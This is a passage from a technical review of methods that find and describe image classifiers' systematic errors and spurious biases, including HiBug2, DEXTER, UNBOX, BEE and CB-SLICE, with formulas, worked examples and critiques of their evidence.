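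### Tables of attributes

HiBug2 describes every image using the same set of attributes, then searches for combinations of attribute values on which the classifier has low accuracy. Chen and colleagues call this approach "tag-then-slice". All images in a slice share the tags that define it, so the slice is coherent as long as the tags are correct.

GPT, the language model that does the tagging, proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as its sharpness. To find attributes that vary within the dataset, HiBug2 prompts GPT to contrast pairs of images. It also prompts GPT for attributes that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. GPT then lists the possible tags for each attribute and assigns every image one tag per attribute.

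The number of possible slices rises quickly. With $n$ attributes that have at most $m$ tags each, the number of combinations of up to $k$ attributes is at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\binom{n}{i}m^i$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose $i$ attributes, and $m^i$ counts the ways to choose one tag for each. Twenty attributes with four tags each give 80 single tags, 3,040 pairs, 72,960 triples and 1,240,320 combinations of four. A simple search would compare every combination with every image.

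HiBug2 avoids most of this work because adding a condition can never increase the number of images in a slice. If only six photographs show a bird on a dock, at most six show a bird on a dock at night. The method discards any slice with fewer than ten images, along with all its subdivisions. It then forms a triple only from two surviving pairs that share a tag, such as "dock, night" and "dock, blurred". Accuracy can't guide the pruning because adding a condition may raise or lower it. In tests with three attributes, the method was about 115 times as fast as the simple search, and with four it was about 510 times as fast.

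After the search, HiBug2 removes every slice on which the classifier does better than on a broader slice containing it. Chen and colleagues count a remaining slice as an error slice if accuracy on it is more than 20 percentage points below overall accuracy. They found 1,086 error slices for a ResNet-18 on photographs of five kinds of bear, using slices with three attributes. One consists of white teddy bears not holding anything, which the network confused with polar bears.

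Some of these slices may meet the threshold by chance. For a classifier with 78% accuracy, about that of the ResNet-18, ten images drawn at random would meet it nearly 5% of the time. Among 10,000 slices of that size, almost 500 would qualify even if the classifier had no real weakness on them. Larger slices are much less likely to qualify by chance, but a user with over a thousand overlapping results needs fresh images to check which ones reflect real weaknesses.

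Chen and colleagues tested the slices on new data by using them to choose 500 extra training images. Accuracy on separate test images rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images instead raised it to 81.7%, so using the slices to choose images added about two points.

### Words drawn from the classifier

Captions and attribute tables describe existing images. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures the classifier assigns to a chosen class. The search doesn't need any of the classifier's training images.

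DEXTER starts with the phrase "a picture of a" followed by a blank. BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills the blank, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws the picture. The classifier then computes the probability that the picture belongs to the target class. To find a word that raises this probability, DEXTER adjusts a list of numbers placed in front of BERT's input, while BERT, the generator and the classifier stay fixed. DEXTER approximates the choice of word with a continuous quantity so that it can compute how a small change in those numbers would affect the classifier's output.

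The signal from the classifier has to pass back through the whole image generator, and it was often too weak on its own. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second term that draws BERT towards the best word found so far. For one class $c$ and one blank, DEXTER minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \phi_c(G(w))-\log s_{y}$$

where $G(w)$ is the picture for the current word $w$, $\phi_c$ is the classifier's probability for the class, $y$ is the best word so far and $s_y$ is the probability that BERT gives it. A word becomes the best so far only if its average over all the times DEXTER has tried it is good, which prevents one lucky picture from deciding the outcome.

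The method needs the classifier's weights to compute these changes. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, removed that requirement for classifiers that users can reach only through an online service. UNBOX generates an image from a prompt, submits it to the classifier and receives only the probabilities. If $s_t$ is the probability of the target class at step $t$, the method computes

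$$T_t=s_t-\bar s_{t-1},\qquad I_t=\max(0,\tau-s_t)$$

where $\bar s_{t-1}$ is a running average of earlier probabilities and $\tau$ is a target level. $T_t$ shows whether the prompt is improving, and $I_t$ shows how far it still has to go. UNBOX converts both into a short instruction in English, such as to keep the current direction and make small changes. One language model uses the instruction to criticise the prompt, and another rewrites it. With up to 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds each on two high-end graphics processors, one class can take just over four hours. DEXTER needs about ten minutes per class on three.

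To look for biases in Waterbirds, UNBOX starts from the prompt "a picture of a bird". Whenever the classifier gives a generated image a high probability, a model that describes images lists five details in it. UNBOX then ranks the details by how often they appear. These included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The ranking shows which details are common in high-probability images, but a common detail may have had no effect on the classifier.

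DEXTER's words for the same task name hardly anything belonging to a bird:

| Method | Words for "landbird" | Words for "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-to-Text | forest, woods, tree, branch | ocean, beach, surfer, boat, dock, water, lake |
| DEXTER | fence, woods, jungle, backyard | seas, sea, lake, harbor |
| BEE | forest, bamboo, ground, field, log, grass, tree | swimming, water, lake, flying, boat, lifeguard, pond |

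The classifier can answer "waterbird" from "lake" alone, which is evidence that it responds to water. This is weaker evidence that water would override the bird, because the classifier has only two possible answers and must give one of them even for a picture of an empty lake.

### Comparing words with the classifier's weights

BEE, in the last row of the table, gets its words from the weights of a classifier built on CLIP. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* to find biases even when every image fits the spurious correlation. Bias-to-Text and LADDER cannot do this because they need errors to examine.

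DrML, by Zhang and colleagues, is an earlier example of testing a CLIP-based classifier with text. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy somewhat different regions of their shared space. Ghosh and colleagues describe DrML as closing this gap so that information can pass between the two. A user could then test a classifier with phrases such as "a waterbird in a forest" instead of photographs. But the user has to supply the phrases, so DrML can only test attributes that someone has thought of.

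BEE ranks a long list of concepts automatically. It adds a single linear layer to CLIP, with one weight vector per class. Each vector starts as CLIP's embedding of the class name, and training moves it towards whatever separates the classes, including the background. Because the vectors remain in CLIP's space, BEE can compare them with the embedding $M(c)$ of any concept $c$. The score for class $k$ is

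$$s_k^{+}(c)=w_k^{\top}M(c)-\min_{k'}w_{k'}^{\top}M(c)$$

Suppose the dot product for "forest" is 0.30 with the landbird vector and 0.18 with the waterbird vector. "Forest" then scores 0.12 for landbirds and 0 for waterbirds. A word equally close to both classes scores 0 for each. Before ranking, a language model and a word database remove concepts that refer to the classes themselves, such as bird names.

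The score subtracts only the concept's similarity to the least similar class, which makes it less selective when there are many classes. Among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a concept can score highly for one class while being just as close to hundreds of others. The score also uses the final weights instead of their change during training, so it would include any association CLIP already had between "waterbird" and "lake". Păduraru and colleagues say that separating CLIP's influence from the dataset's remains an open problem.

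The BEE paper tested some concepts by adding them to pictures. BEE had linked firemen to ImageNet's "fire truck" class. A CLIP classifier trained on ImageNet recognised the peafowl in all 1,000 generated pictures of the bird alone. When the pictures also contained firemen, it recognised the peafowl in only 5.3% and labelled 93.4% as fire trucks, although none showed a fire truck. The accuracy of ResNet-50, which is unrelated to CLIP, fell from 100% to 30.1% on the same pictures.

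This is stronger evidence than a match between a word and a group of errors, because the prediction changed when the concept did. The pictures may have differed in other ways, such as the size of the bird. In another test, adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of Bernese mountain dogs lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 10.6%, but only 37.2% of the pictures were classified as "American lobster", the class that BEE had predicted. Clutter or a less visible dog may explain some of the other errors.

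### Retraining with the words

To use words for repair, a developer has to turn them into group labels for the training images. Bias-to-Text, DEXTER and UNBOX do this with CLIP. For DEXTER, Carnemolla and colleagues average the embeddings of the four words found for each class:

$$\bar t_c=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}f_{text}(w_{c,i})$$

They then compare every training image with both averages. For example, a waterbird image with a similarity of 0.27 to the landbird words and 0.22 to the waterbird words gets the label "waterbird on land". This sorts the images into four groups, which group DRO uses to train a new classifier.

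LADDER repairs a classifier by retraining only its final layer. For each hypothesis, it trains a separate final layer on held-out images, balanced between those with and without the hypothesized attribute. It then classifies each new image with the layer whose attribute fits the image best. If the held-out images came from the official Waterbirds validation set, which is balanced, LADDER had more informative data than the training set offers.

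The results below come from the comparison in *UNBOX*, which repeats most of the figures reported earlier in *DEXTER*. JTT and Correct-n-Contrast use neither words nor true group labels.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| JTT | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| UNBOX | 88.6% | 90.01% |
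| DEXTER | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| Bias-to-Text | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| LADDER | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| Group DRO with the true groups | 89.9% | 90.0% |

All four word-based methods come close to group DRO with the true groups, and some exceed it, though probably not because their groups are better than the annotated ones. Group DRO's own results varied between runs by 1.3 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA, and Sagawa and colleagues had earlier reached only 86.0% on Waterbirds with the same method. Differences in training could therefore explain the order of the last five rows.

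Correct-n-Contrast, the more useful comparison, reaches 88.5% on Waterbirds, practically the same as UNBOX, without identifying the background. Most of the improvement over ordinary training is therefore possible without describing the bias in words, although developers can also use a description to understand what the problem is.

The repair also does not require very exact words. DEXTER uses "harbor" and "backyard" where Bias-to-Text uses "ocean" and "forest", but both pairs divide the images into water and land. In a test of the resulting labels, DEXTER had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.99 for one class and 0.76 for the other. Bias-to-Text scored 0.99 and 0.75. The procedure also suits Waterbirds because any image that lacks its own class's usual background has the other class's background. For CelebA, DEXTER uses words for only one of the two classes, as Bias-to-Text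 does.

DEXTER and UNBOX need no images to find words that describe a classifier's failures, but their method of repair requires the labelled training set and produces a new classifier. Someone who can access a classifier only through an online service could use UNBOX to look for a bias, but would still depend on the owner to fix it.

Păduraru and colleagues tested repair in a harder setting, after removing every bias-conflicting image from the training data. Group DRO can't help there, because the groups it would emphasise are empty. They instead added a penalty for each concept $b$ that BEE had found:

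$$\mathcal{L}_{reg}(b)=\frac{\tau^2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(w_k^{\top}M(b)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j^{\top}M(b)\Big)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ is a fixed scale. The penalty is zero when all the classes are equally close to the concept, so it discourages the classifier from using "forest" to tell birds apart. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 43.2% to 57.9%. Random concepts unrelated to the classes gave 46.6%, so choosing the right concepts accounted for about 11 of the 15 points gained. On CelebA the method had almost no effect (10.4%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary training).

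### Biases of the models that supply the words

These methods all rely on other models, which have their own biases. A captioner may mention a person's sex more readily than the lighting. An image generator may draw most women with blond hair. A language model may suggest biases that people often discuss, whether or not the classifier has them.

*Bias-to-Text* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Kim and colleagues, acknowledges that a captioner's biases can produce the wrong keywords and presents the CLIP score as the remedy. The score can be used to reject keywords that don't fit the misclassified images, but not to recover ones the captioner left out, and CLIP may fail to recognize some of the same concepts as the captioner. BEE can also miss concepts that captions omit, because although it works from weights, its list of concepts comes from captions.

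Chen and colleagues reply that a few wrong tags in HiBug2 will hardly change a slice's average accuracy. They also check GPT's output against the permitted tags and allow the answer "not visible". Their argument holds for occasional errors in large slices, but in a slice of ten images, three wrong tags could decide the result. Adding images also won't help if GPT regularly misses an attribute.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether misleading starting words would distort DEXTER's results. They started the search for the "tiger" class with "lion", and the method still recovered features of the tiger class. They also added the most prominent feature from each written explanation to the image prompt. This increased the classifier's response, which suggests that the classifier uses the feature and that the language model did not invent it.

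Neither test rules out a bias in the generator. DEXTER's words for blond hair in CelebA were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". If Stable Diffusion tends to draw women with blond hair, its pictures for "woman" would activate the class because of the hair, and DEXTER could produce the same word for an unbiased classifier. Checking this would require pictures of women and men with the same hair colour.

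It can be hard to tell from DEXTER's written reports whether a bias is real. Carnemolla and colleagues trained a classifier to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using data with too many men in the younger group. The report on that group mentioned men only as a "slight focus", after listing possible biases in skin tone and facial features that the researchers had not planted. Those two could be real properties of the classifier, artifacts of the image generator or unsupported claims from the language model, and a user who didn't already know about the planted bias might investigate the wrong bias first.

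Some cues are also hard to name. *UNBOX* gives the example of ImageNet's howler monkey class, where many photographs show dense foliage with subtle textures and shapes. Changing the words of the prompt barely affected the classifier's output, so the search had little to guide it and often failed to settle on a description. LADDER similarly assumes that biases show up in text. Its language model would have no basis for a hypothesis about an attribute that captions, reports and file records all omit.

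## Finding error slices with a concept bottleneck model

CB-SLICE, the method of Konforti and colleagues, takes its explanations from a concept bottleneck model, which uses named concepts in its own computation. Captioners, language models and CLIP, by contrast, are separate from the classifier they describe.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A concept encoder $g$ turns an image $x$ into a list of concept predictions $\hat c$, such as 0.9 for "black wing" and 0.2 for "hooked bill". A label predictor $f$ then computes the class from this list alone:

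$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

Concept bottlenecks are an old idea that *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applied to modern networks. A developer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to have one unit per concept, and adds a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept's label. Images therefore need a label for every concept as well as for the class, but only during training.

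Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent training** fits the encoder to the concept labels and the label predictor to the true concepts. The label predictor first meets the encoder's mistakes when the model is in use.
- **Sequential training** fits the encoder first, then fits the label predictor to the encoder's outputs, so that it can adapt to those mistakes.
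- **Joint training** fits both parts at once, minimising the class loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss. With a small $\lambda$, the encoder can distort the concepts if that helps to predict the class.

On CUB, the 200-species dataset that supplied the birds for Waterbirds, the independent, sequential and joint bottleneck models misclassified 24.0%, 24.3% and 19.9% of the test images, respectively, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays graded for arthritis, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network.

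Intervention means overwriting a predicted concept and recomputing the class. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact can set that concept to 0 and see how the predicted grade changes. On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten concepts with their true values reduced the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

Intervening on a concept also shows whether the prediction depends on it. The label predictor's only inputs are the concept values, so if overwriting "medium size" changes the class, the prediction depended on that value. Domino's phrases can't be tested this way because changing a phrase has no effect on the classifier. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not the bird or the knee. Swelling could therefore help a model predict arthritis even if it doesn't cause arthritis.

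A concept bottleneck model explains only the step from concepts to class. It does not show why the encoder predicted "medium size", and the encoder may have relied on the background. Koh and colleagues tested this risk with TravelingBirds, a dataset in which each species appears in one kind of scene in training and a different one at test time. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the bottleneck models misclassified between 48% and 50%. The researchers attribute the improvement to species sharing concepts, so that each concept appears against many backgrounds. This helps less in the Waterbirds dataset, because a concept common among waterbirds will usually appear over water.

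### Step 1: choosing the concepts

CB-SLICE starts from the held-out images that the bottleneck model misclassifies, and looks for the concepts that most affect its predictions on them. It borrows a score from Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, who devised it to decide which concepts an expert should check first. For concept $i$ the score is the expected change in the prediction:

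$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{KL}(\hat y_{\hat c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D_{KL}(\hat y_{\hat c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

Here $\hat y_{\hat c_i=0}$ is the prediction after setting the concept $\hat c_i$ to 0. The divergence $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln(p_c/q_c)$ measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities, $p$ and $q$, are, and is zero when they are identical.

Suppose the model gives an image probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) for landbird and waterbird, and the concept a probability of 0.9. Setting the concept to 0 changes the prediction to (0.2, 0.8), a divergence of 0.335. Setting it to 1 gives (0.65, 0.35), a divergence of only 0.005. The score is

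$$T_i=0.1\times0.335+0.9\times0.005\approx0.038$$

Most of the score comes from the value that the encoder considers unlikely. If the encoder had assigned the concept a probability of 0.99, with the other numbers unchanged, the score would fall to about 0.009. A concept that the encoder gets confidently wrong can therefore rank low even when it caused the error.

Shin and colleagues also tried ranking concepts by the difference between their predicted and true values. Correcting concepts in that order worked exceptionally well, but they considered this impractical because the true values are unknown when a model is in use. This objection would not apply to CB-SLICE, which has the true values for its held-out images and needs them in the next step.

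CB-SLICE averages the scores over the misclassified images of each true class and keeps the top ten concepts per class. Averaging by class prevents the class with the most errors from dominating the selection. On Waterbirds, this reduces 116 concepts to at most 20. MNIST-Sum, the digit-pair dataset, has only nine concepts, so this step removes none of them.

### Step 2: grouping the mistakes

CB-SLICE next converts each remaining concept probability into a logit:

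$$h_i=\ln\frac{\hat c_i}{1-\hat c_i}$$

The logit turns a probability of 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 2.2 and 0.99 into 4.6, which spreads out values that crowd together near 1. Konforti and colleagues cite evidence that Gaussian distributions describe such logits well, and fit a Gaussian mixture model to them, with each component of the mixture as a slice.

Similar logits don't guarantee similar mistakes. An image of a 2 that the encoder reads correctly and an image of a 3 that it misreads as a 2 may have almost the same logits. CB-SLICE therefore adds two losses to the mixture's own:

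$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{GMM}+\lambda\,(\mathcal L_{true}+\mathcal L_{pred})$$

Each added loss comes from a small linear classifier that receives only the probabilities that an image belongs to each slice. One classifier predicts the image's true concepts, and the other predicts the concepts the bottleneck model assigned to it. They can do this well only if the images in a slice share both their true and predicted concepts. A slice that mixed real 2s with misread 3s would have a high $\mathcal L_{true}$, and training would tend to separate them. Domino's mixture model uses true and predicted classes for a similar purpose.

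The mixture often has few images to fit. The group accuracies that Konforti and colleagues report imply that their sequential model misclassified about 115 of the Waterbirds validation images. They divided these into ten slices, averaging about 12 images each. Each slice has one weight, plus a centre and a spread for each concept, so the mixture has between 210 and 410 parameters, depending on how many concepts the two classes share. About 61 of the mistakes are waterbirds over water, which belong to neither ground-truth slice, so a correct grouping should also include slices that are not in the ground truth.

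### Step 3: explaining a slice

To explain slice $S_j$, CB-SLICE reuses the formula of step 1 but measures the change in slice membership instead of the change in class:

$$\text{ECSA}_i(x)=\mathbb E_{v\sim\text{Bern}(\hat c_i)}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P(S_j\mid x,\hat c_i=v)\,\|\,P(S_j\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

As before, the expectation weights the value 1 by $\hat c_i$ and the value 0 by $1-\hat c_i$. CB-SLICE averages each concept's score over the slice's members and uses the highest-scoring concepts as the slice's keywords. Each keyword is labeled with whether the encoder mostly predicts the concept as present or absent. Konforti and colleagues also mark whether that prediction is right, which a phrase from CLIP cannot show.

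The score identifies the concepts that make a slice coherent, which may not be the concepts that caused the wrong predictions. Step 1 limits the candidates to concepts that influence the class, but it averages over all the errors of a class rather than over those in one slice. To test whether the keywords caused the errors in a slice, a user can intervene by replacing them with their true values in every image of the slice, then count how many predictions become correct.

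### Ranking the slices and choosing their number

Some slices collect unrelated mistakes, so CB-SLICE ranks them by two properties. Misprediction coherence, $MC_j$, is 1 when every image in a slice receives the same wrong class and 0 when the wrong classes are evenly spread. Semantic compactness, $SC_j$, is the average cosine similarity between the members' logits and the centre of the slice. The combined score is

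$$SI_j=\frac{1-e^{-N_j/\tau}}{2}\Big(MC_j+\frac{1+SC_j}{2}\Big)$$

where $N_j$ is the size of the slice and $\tau$ sets how strongly the score penalises small ones. In a two-class task, a slice in which 90% of the images receive the same class has a coherence of 0.53. With a compactness of 0.8, its score would be 0.72 before the size penalty and 0.45 after it if $N_j=\tau$.

This ranking leaves out images the model classified correctly, and a slice made only of mistakes can mislead a user about the wider group. Before calling this group an error slice, a user has to find all the held-out images that fit the keywords and measure the model's accuracy on them.

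Konforti and colleagues propose choosing the number of slices by watching the training loss. On MNIST-Sum, the loss levelled off at about five to ten slices, the same range in which Precision@10, MGF and the accuracy of the two linear classifiers stopped improving. A user without ground truth could therefore stop adding slices once the loss is flat. For their main experiments, Konforti and colleagues instead used the settings that gave the linear classifiers the highest accuracy, which resulted in 7 to 16 slices, including 15 for the joint model on MNIST-Sum. The loss curve seems to give only a rough range, and the published comparison covers only MNIST-Sum, an artificial dataset.

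### Landbirds mistaken for waterbirds

One slice from Waterbirds contains landbirds over water that the model misclassifies as waterbirds. Bias-to-Text and Domino would typically describe such a group by its background. CB-SLICE's keywords include "medium size", a concept the encoder wrongly predicted as present. Konforti and colleagues found that about 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized are waterbirds and about 5% are landbirds. Among medium-sized birds over a lake, nearly all are waterbirds. It is therefore reasonable for a label predictor that receives both "medium size" and "lake" to predict "waterbird".

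They argue that the background alone cannot explain the failure, because the model classifies about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. That is reasonable for the label predictor, but the background may still be why the encoder got the size wrong. If medium-sized waterbirds appear over water as often as other waterbirds do, about nine in ten medium-sized birds in the training set are over water, compared with 26% of all birds. Water is then a strong cue for "medium size". The spurious bias could therefore affect the concept instead of the class, and would appear in the keywords as a mistake about size. Pasting the same landbirds onto land and checking whether "medium size" disappears would test this.

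A second example from the same dataset combines the concepts "medium size", "no black bill" and "no small size". Konforti and colleagues report that the probability of each class given these concepts is about 0 for landbirds and 0.15 for waterbirds. These should add up to 1, since there are only two classes. The figures may instead be the share of each class that has this combination, which would still favour waterbirds.

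### Digit pairs with every concept right

In MNIST-Sum, CB-SLICE finds a slice of (1,1) pairs that are not red. The encoder identifies both digits correctly, but the model predicts the wrong sum. Images with a 1 on the left are common, as are images with a 1 on the right, but few non-red images have both. Konforti and colleagues conclude that the label predictor was trained on too few examples of this combination.

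The label predictor is a single linear layer, which can add two digits. If it gives each possible sum $s$ a score of $2s(a+b)-s^2$ for digits $a$ and $b$, the correct sum always scores highest. For (1,1), the sums 1, 2 and 3 score 3, 4 and 3. Since the model could have represented the right rule, its failure comes from what it learned in training.

The two examples need different repairs. The encoder gets the landbirds' size wrong, and an expert who corrected it could fix the prediction. The developer can improve the concept, for instance by adding more landbirds that the encoder classifies as medium-sized. The digit pairs' concepts already have their true values, so an expert has nothing to correct, and the developer needs more examples of the combination. CB-SLICE found another encoder failure, in which 3s on the right were misclassified as 2s. It also found a slice of blond men without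 a big nose, a combination that Konforti and colleagues put at about 1.5%, against about 22% for the corresponding women.

This distinction is CB-SLICE's most useful addition to the earlier methods, because a phrase such as "a photo of the digit 1" would fit either kind of failure. Konforti and colleagues base the method on the argument that systematic errors in a bottleneck model must come from its concept predictions, but on their own digit pairs the model makes systematic errors even though its concept predictions are perfect.

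### What the ablations show

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to measure its contribution. Konforti and colleagues ran four such tests:

| Part tested | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting concepts in step 1 | Waterbirds, joint model | Selected concepts beat the full list on Precision@10, MGF and the ranking score |
| The two added losses | MNIST-Sum, joint model | The mixture with both losses did best |
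| Mixture model or a linear layer | MNIST-Sum, both models | The mixture raised the accuracy of the linear classifiers by up to about 10 points |
| ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121 as the encoder | Waterbirds, both models | Precision@10 stayed near 0.8, while MGF fell by 9 to 10 points |

The gain from selecting concepts is the most informative of these results, since Precision@10 and MGF depend on the true groups. The ranking score is weaker evidence because it measures compactness among the concepts in use, which differ between the two versions. The advantage of the mixture over the linear layer also needs some caution, because both versions directly optimise the measure and the mixture has about twice as many parameters.

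With DenseNet-121, MGF fell from 0.70 to 0.61 for the sequential model and from 0.76 to 0.66 for the joint one. So the slices as a whole became less pure, although the top ten images remained as good. None of the tests covers CelebA or MetaShift, so it is unclear how much each part matters on real photographs whose concept labels contain errors.

### When the concept list misses the bias

CB-SLICE can describe a slice only with concepts from its annotations. Without the four backgrounds that Konforti and colleagues added to the Waterbirds list, the encoder could still confuse water with size, and the keywords would include only size. The user would get a coherent slice with a misleading explanation and no sign that a concept was missing.

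The researchers acknowledge that CB-SLICE may do worse when the concepts are incomplete, and suggest that future work could use bottleneck models designed for that case. Shin and colleagues tested the effect of missing concepts on synthetic data. When the model had all the relevant concepts, correcting every one eliminated its errors. When half were hidden, correcting all the visible ones still left an error of about 13%. The concept list doesn't contain the cause of such errors, so CB-SLICE would have to attribute them to something else.

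An established test for this weakness is to remove concepts from the data. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cuts CUB's concepts from 112 to 22, and those of AwA2, a set of animal photographs, from 85 to 9. The equivalent test for CB-SLICE would be to remove the four background concepts from Waterbirds and examine its output.

### When the concept labels are wrong

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. The most popular, CUB, appeared in 72 of them. Its concept labels are noisy, and some are missing and some are subjective. CelebA's concept labels are also noisy and subjective.

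To measure the effect of such noise, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped concept labels at random before training:

| Share of labels flipped | Class accuracy, CUB | Class accuracy, AwA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 41.9% |

When labels were flipped, about 23% of CUB's concepts lost more accuracy than average. With 20% of the labels flipped, the model got these concepts right 66% of the time and the others 99%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts all came from this less accurate group, and the model also tended to be uncertain about them.

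Step 1 of CB-SLICE favours concepts that are influential and uncertain, so it would tend to select fragile concepts. A slice could then reflect poor annotation instead of a bias in the images. Finding poor annotation would be useful, but the keywords would not show which of the two caused the slice. Random flips are also less harmful than some real errors. If CLIP, which labelled most of MetaShift's concepts, regularly misses a concept in dark photographs, the errors will form a pattern that looks like a slice.

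Waterbirds has a related problem. Konforti and colleagues follow the preprocessing of Koh and colleagues, who gave every bird of a species the concept values most common in that species. Shin and colleagues point out that most photographs of the black tern show black underparts and some show white ones, but this procedure labels them all black. If the encoder correctly predicts white underparts, the prediction counts as wrong, so CB-SLICE may mark a keyword as mispredicted even though the prediction matches the photograph.

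### When concepts carry extra information

A concept prediction can contain more than its name suggests. If the encoder gives "black wing" a probability of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another, the label predictor can tell the two apart by the exact number. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the class when

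$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

so that its predicted value reveals more about the class than its true value does.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) demonstrated leakage with models that had a single concept. A jointly trained model made far fewer errors than a predictor given the concept's true value, which is possible only if the concept unit carried extra information. Independent and sequential models did about as well as that predictor, because their encoders never learn from the class labels. Leakage is also hard to notice. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to predict "male". An explanation that blamed "young" for an error would identify the right unit but mislead the reader about what that unit encodes.

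Konforti and colleagues guard against this by giving the label predictor hard concepts, which are 1 if the probability is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Probabilities of 0.91 and 0.97 therefore both become 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls hard concepts an ad hoc form of bottleneck. A joint encoder could still signal the class by switching an irrelevant concept on or off.

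Using hard concepts limits the information that reaches the label predictor, but CB-SLICE still clusters images by their concept logits. Two images with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99 for a concept give the label predictor the same input for that concept, but their logits are far apart in the mixture model. If the logit of "medium size" also contains information about the background, CB-SLICE could separate landbirds on water from other mistakes using information that the label predictor never received. That would help it recover the known slices but weaken the claim that its explanations follow the model's reasoning. Clustering the hard concepts instead would show how much of its success depends on this extra information.

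### A different model from the one in use

CB-SLICE explains the bottleneck model, but most developers want to know about an ordinary classifier they already have, and the two can fail at very different rates on the same images. On MetaShift, Konforti and colleagues' joint bottleneck model correctly classified 38% of cats outdoors and 42% of dogs indoors, both at least 30 percentage points below their ordinary network. On the (1,1) pairs without red, where both bottleneck models always failed, the ordinary network classified 35.7% correctly.

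The authors reply that training a separate model for analysis is increasingly common, and FACTS, with its amplified network, is an example. They add that bottleneck models are closing the accuracy gap with ordinary networks, and cite *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025). In one of that paper's experiments, models predict whether eleven digits add up to more than a quarter of the maximum. Only five of the digits are available as concepts, and photographs of house numbers replace the handwritten digits at test time. With all five concepts corrected, the paper's model, MixCEM, beat three other concept-based models by about 31, 7 and 3 points of AUC. This is progress in using corrections when concepts are incomplete, but a bottleneck model may still not fail on the same images as someone else's classifier.

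Closing the accuracy gap can also weaken the link between concepts and predictions that CB-SLICE depends on. Some concept-based models gain accuracy by letting the label predictor use information from outside the concepts. Koh and colleagues warned that such a side channel prevents clean interventions, because it may still carry the concept that the user has just overwritten. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests for reliance on outside information by giving a model deliberately wrong concepts. If the model's accuracy barely falls, it is bypassing its bottleneck.

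The remaining suggestion is to build the bottleneck on top of an existing network. This would bring the analysis closer to the classifier being studied, but an ordinary network may not represent the concepts in a usable form. When Koh and colleagues used linear predictors to read CUB's concepts from such a network, 9.3% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 3.4% for the sequential bottleneck model. A developer can avoid this problem by treating CB-SLICE's keywords as hypotheses and measuring the existing classifier's accuracy on held-out images that match them, such as images of cats outdoors.

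## Finding biases with concepts learned from activations

CB-SLICE can report only concepts that someone has listed and labelled in advance. Methods can avoid this limit by treating recurring patterns in a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for an image, as concepts. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) still started with a list of concept names, used an image generator to draw each one, and flagged a concept as spurious if its link to a class varied between clusters of the training images. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoBalT, which needs no list. CoBalT splits images into regions, groups similar regions into concepts, and trains a new classifier on batches that balance those concepts. This classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of about 90% on Waterbirds.

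Both methods train a new classifier. Later work uses learned concepts to examine a classifier or dataset that already exists.

### Gradient probes

Vitry and colleagues analyze a trained classifier without changing its weights. They need held-out images with class labels, but no labels for backgrounds or other attributes. They split the classifier just before its output layer into a part $g$, which turns an image $x$ into activations $a=g(x)$, and a part $h$, which turns the activations into class scores. The split comes after a step that replaces negative values with zero, so no activation is negative.

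For each class $y$, the method takes the images that the classifier assigned to $y$, rightly or wrongly. It crops patches from them, resizes the patches and passes them through $g$. The results form a matrix $A_y$ with one row per patch. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this matrix as the product of two smaller ones:

$$(U_y,W_y)=\arg\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\,\lVert A_y-UW^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

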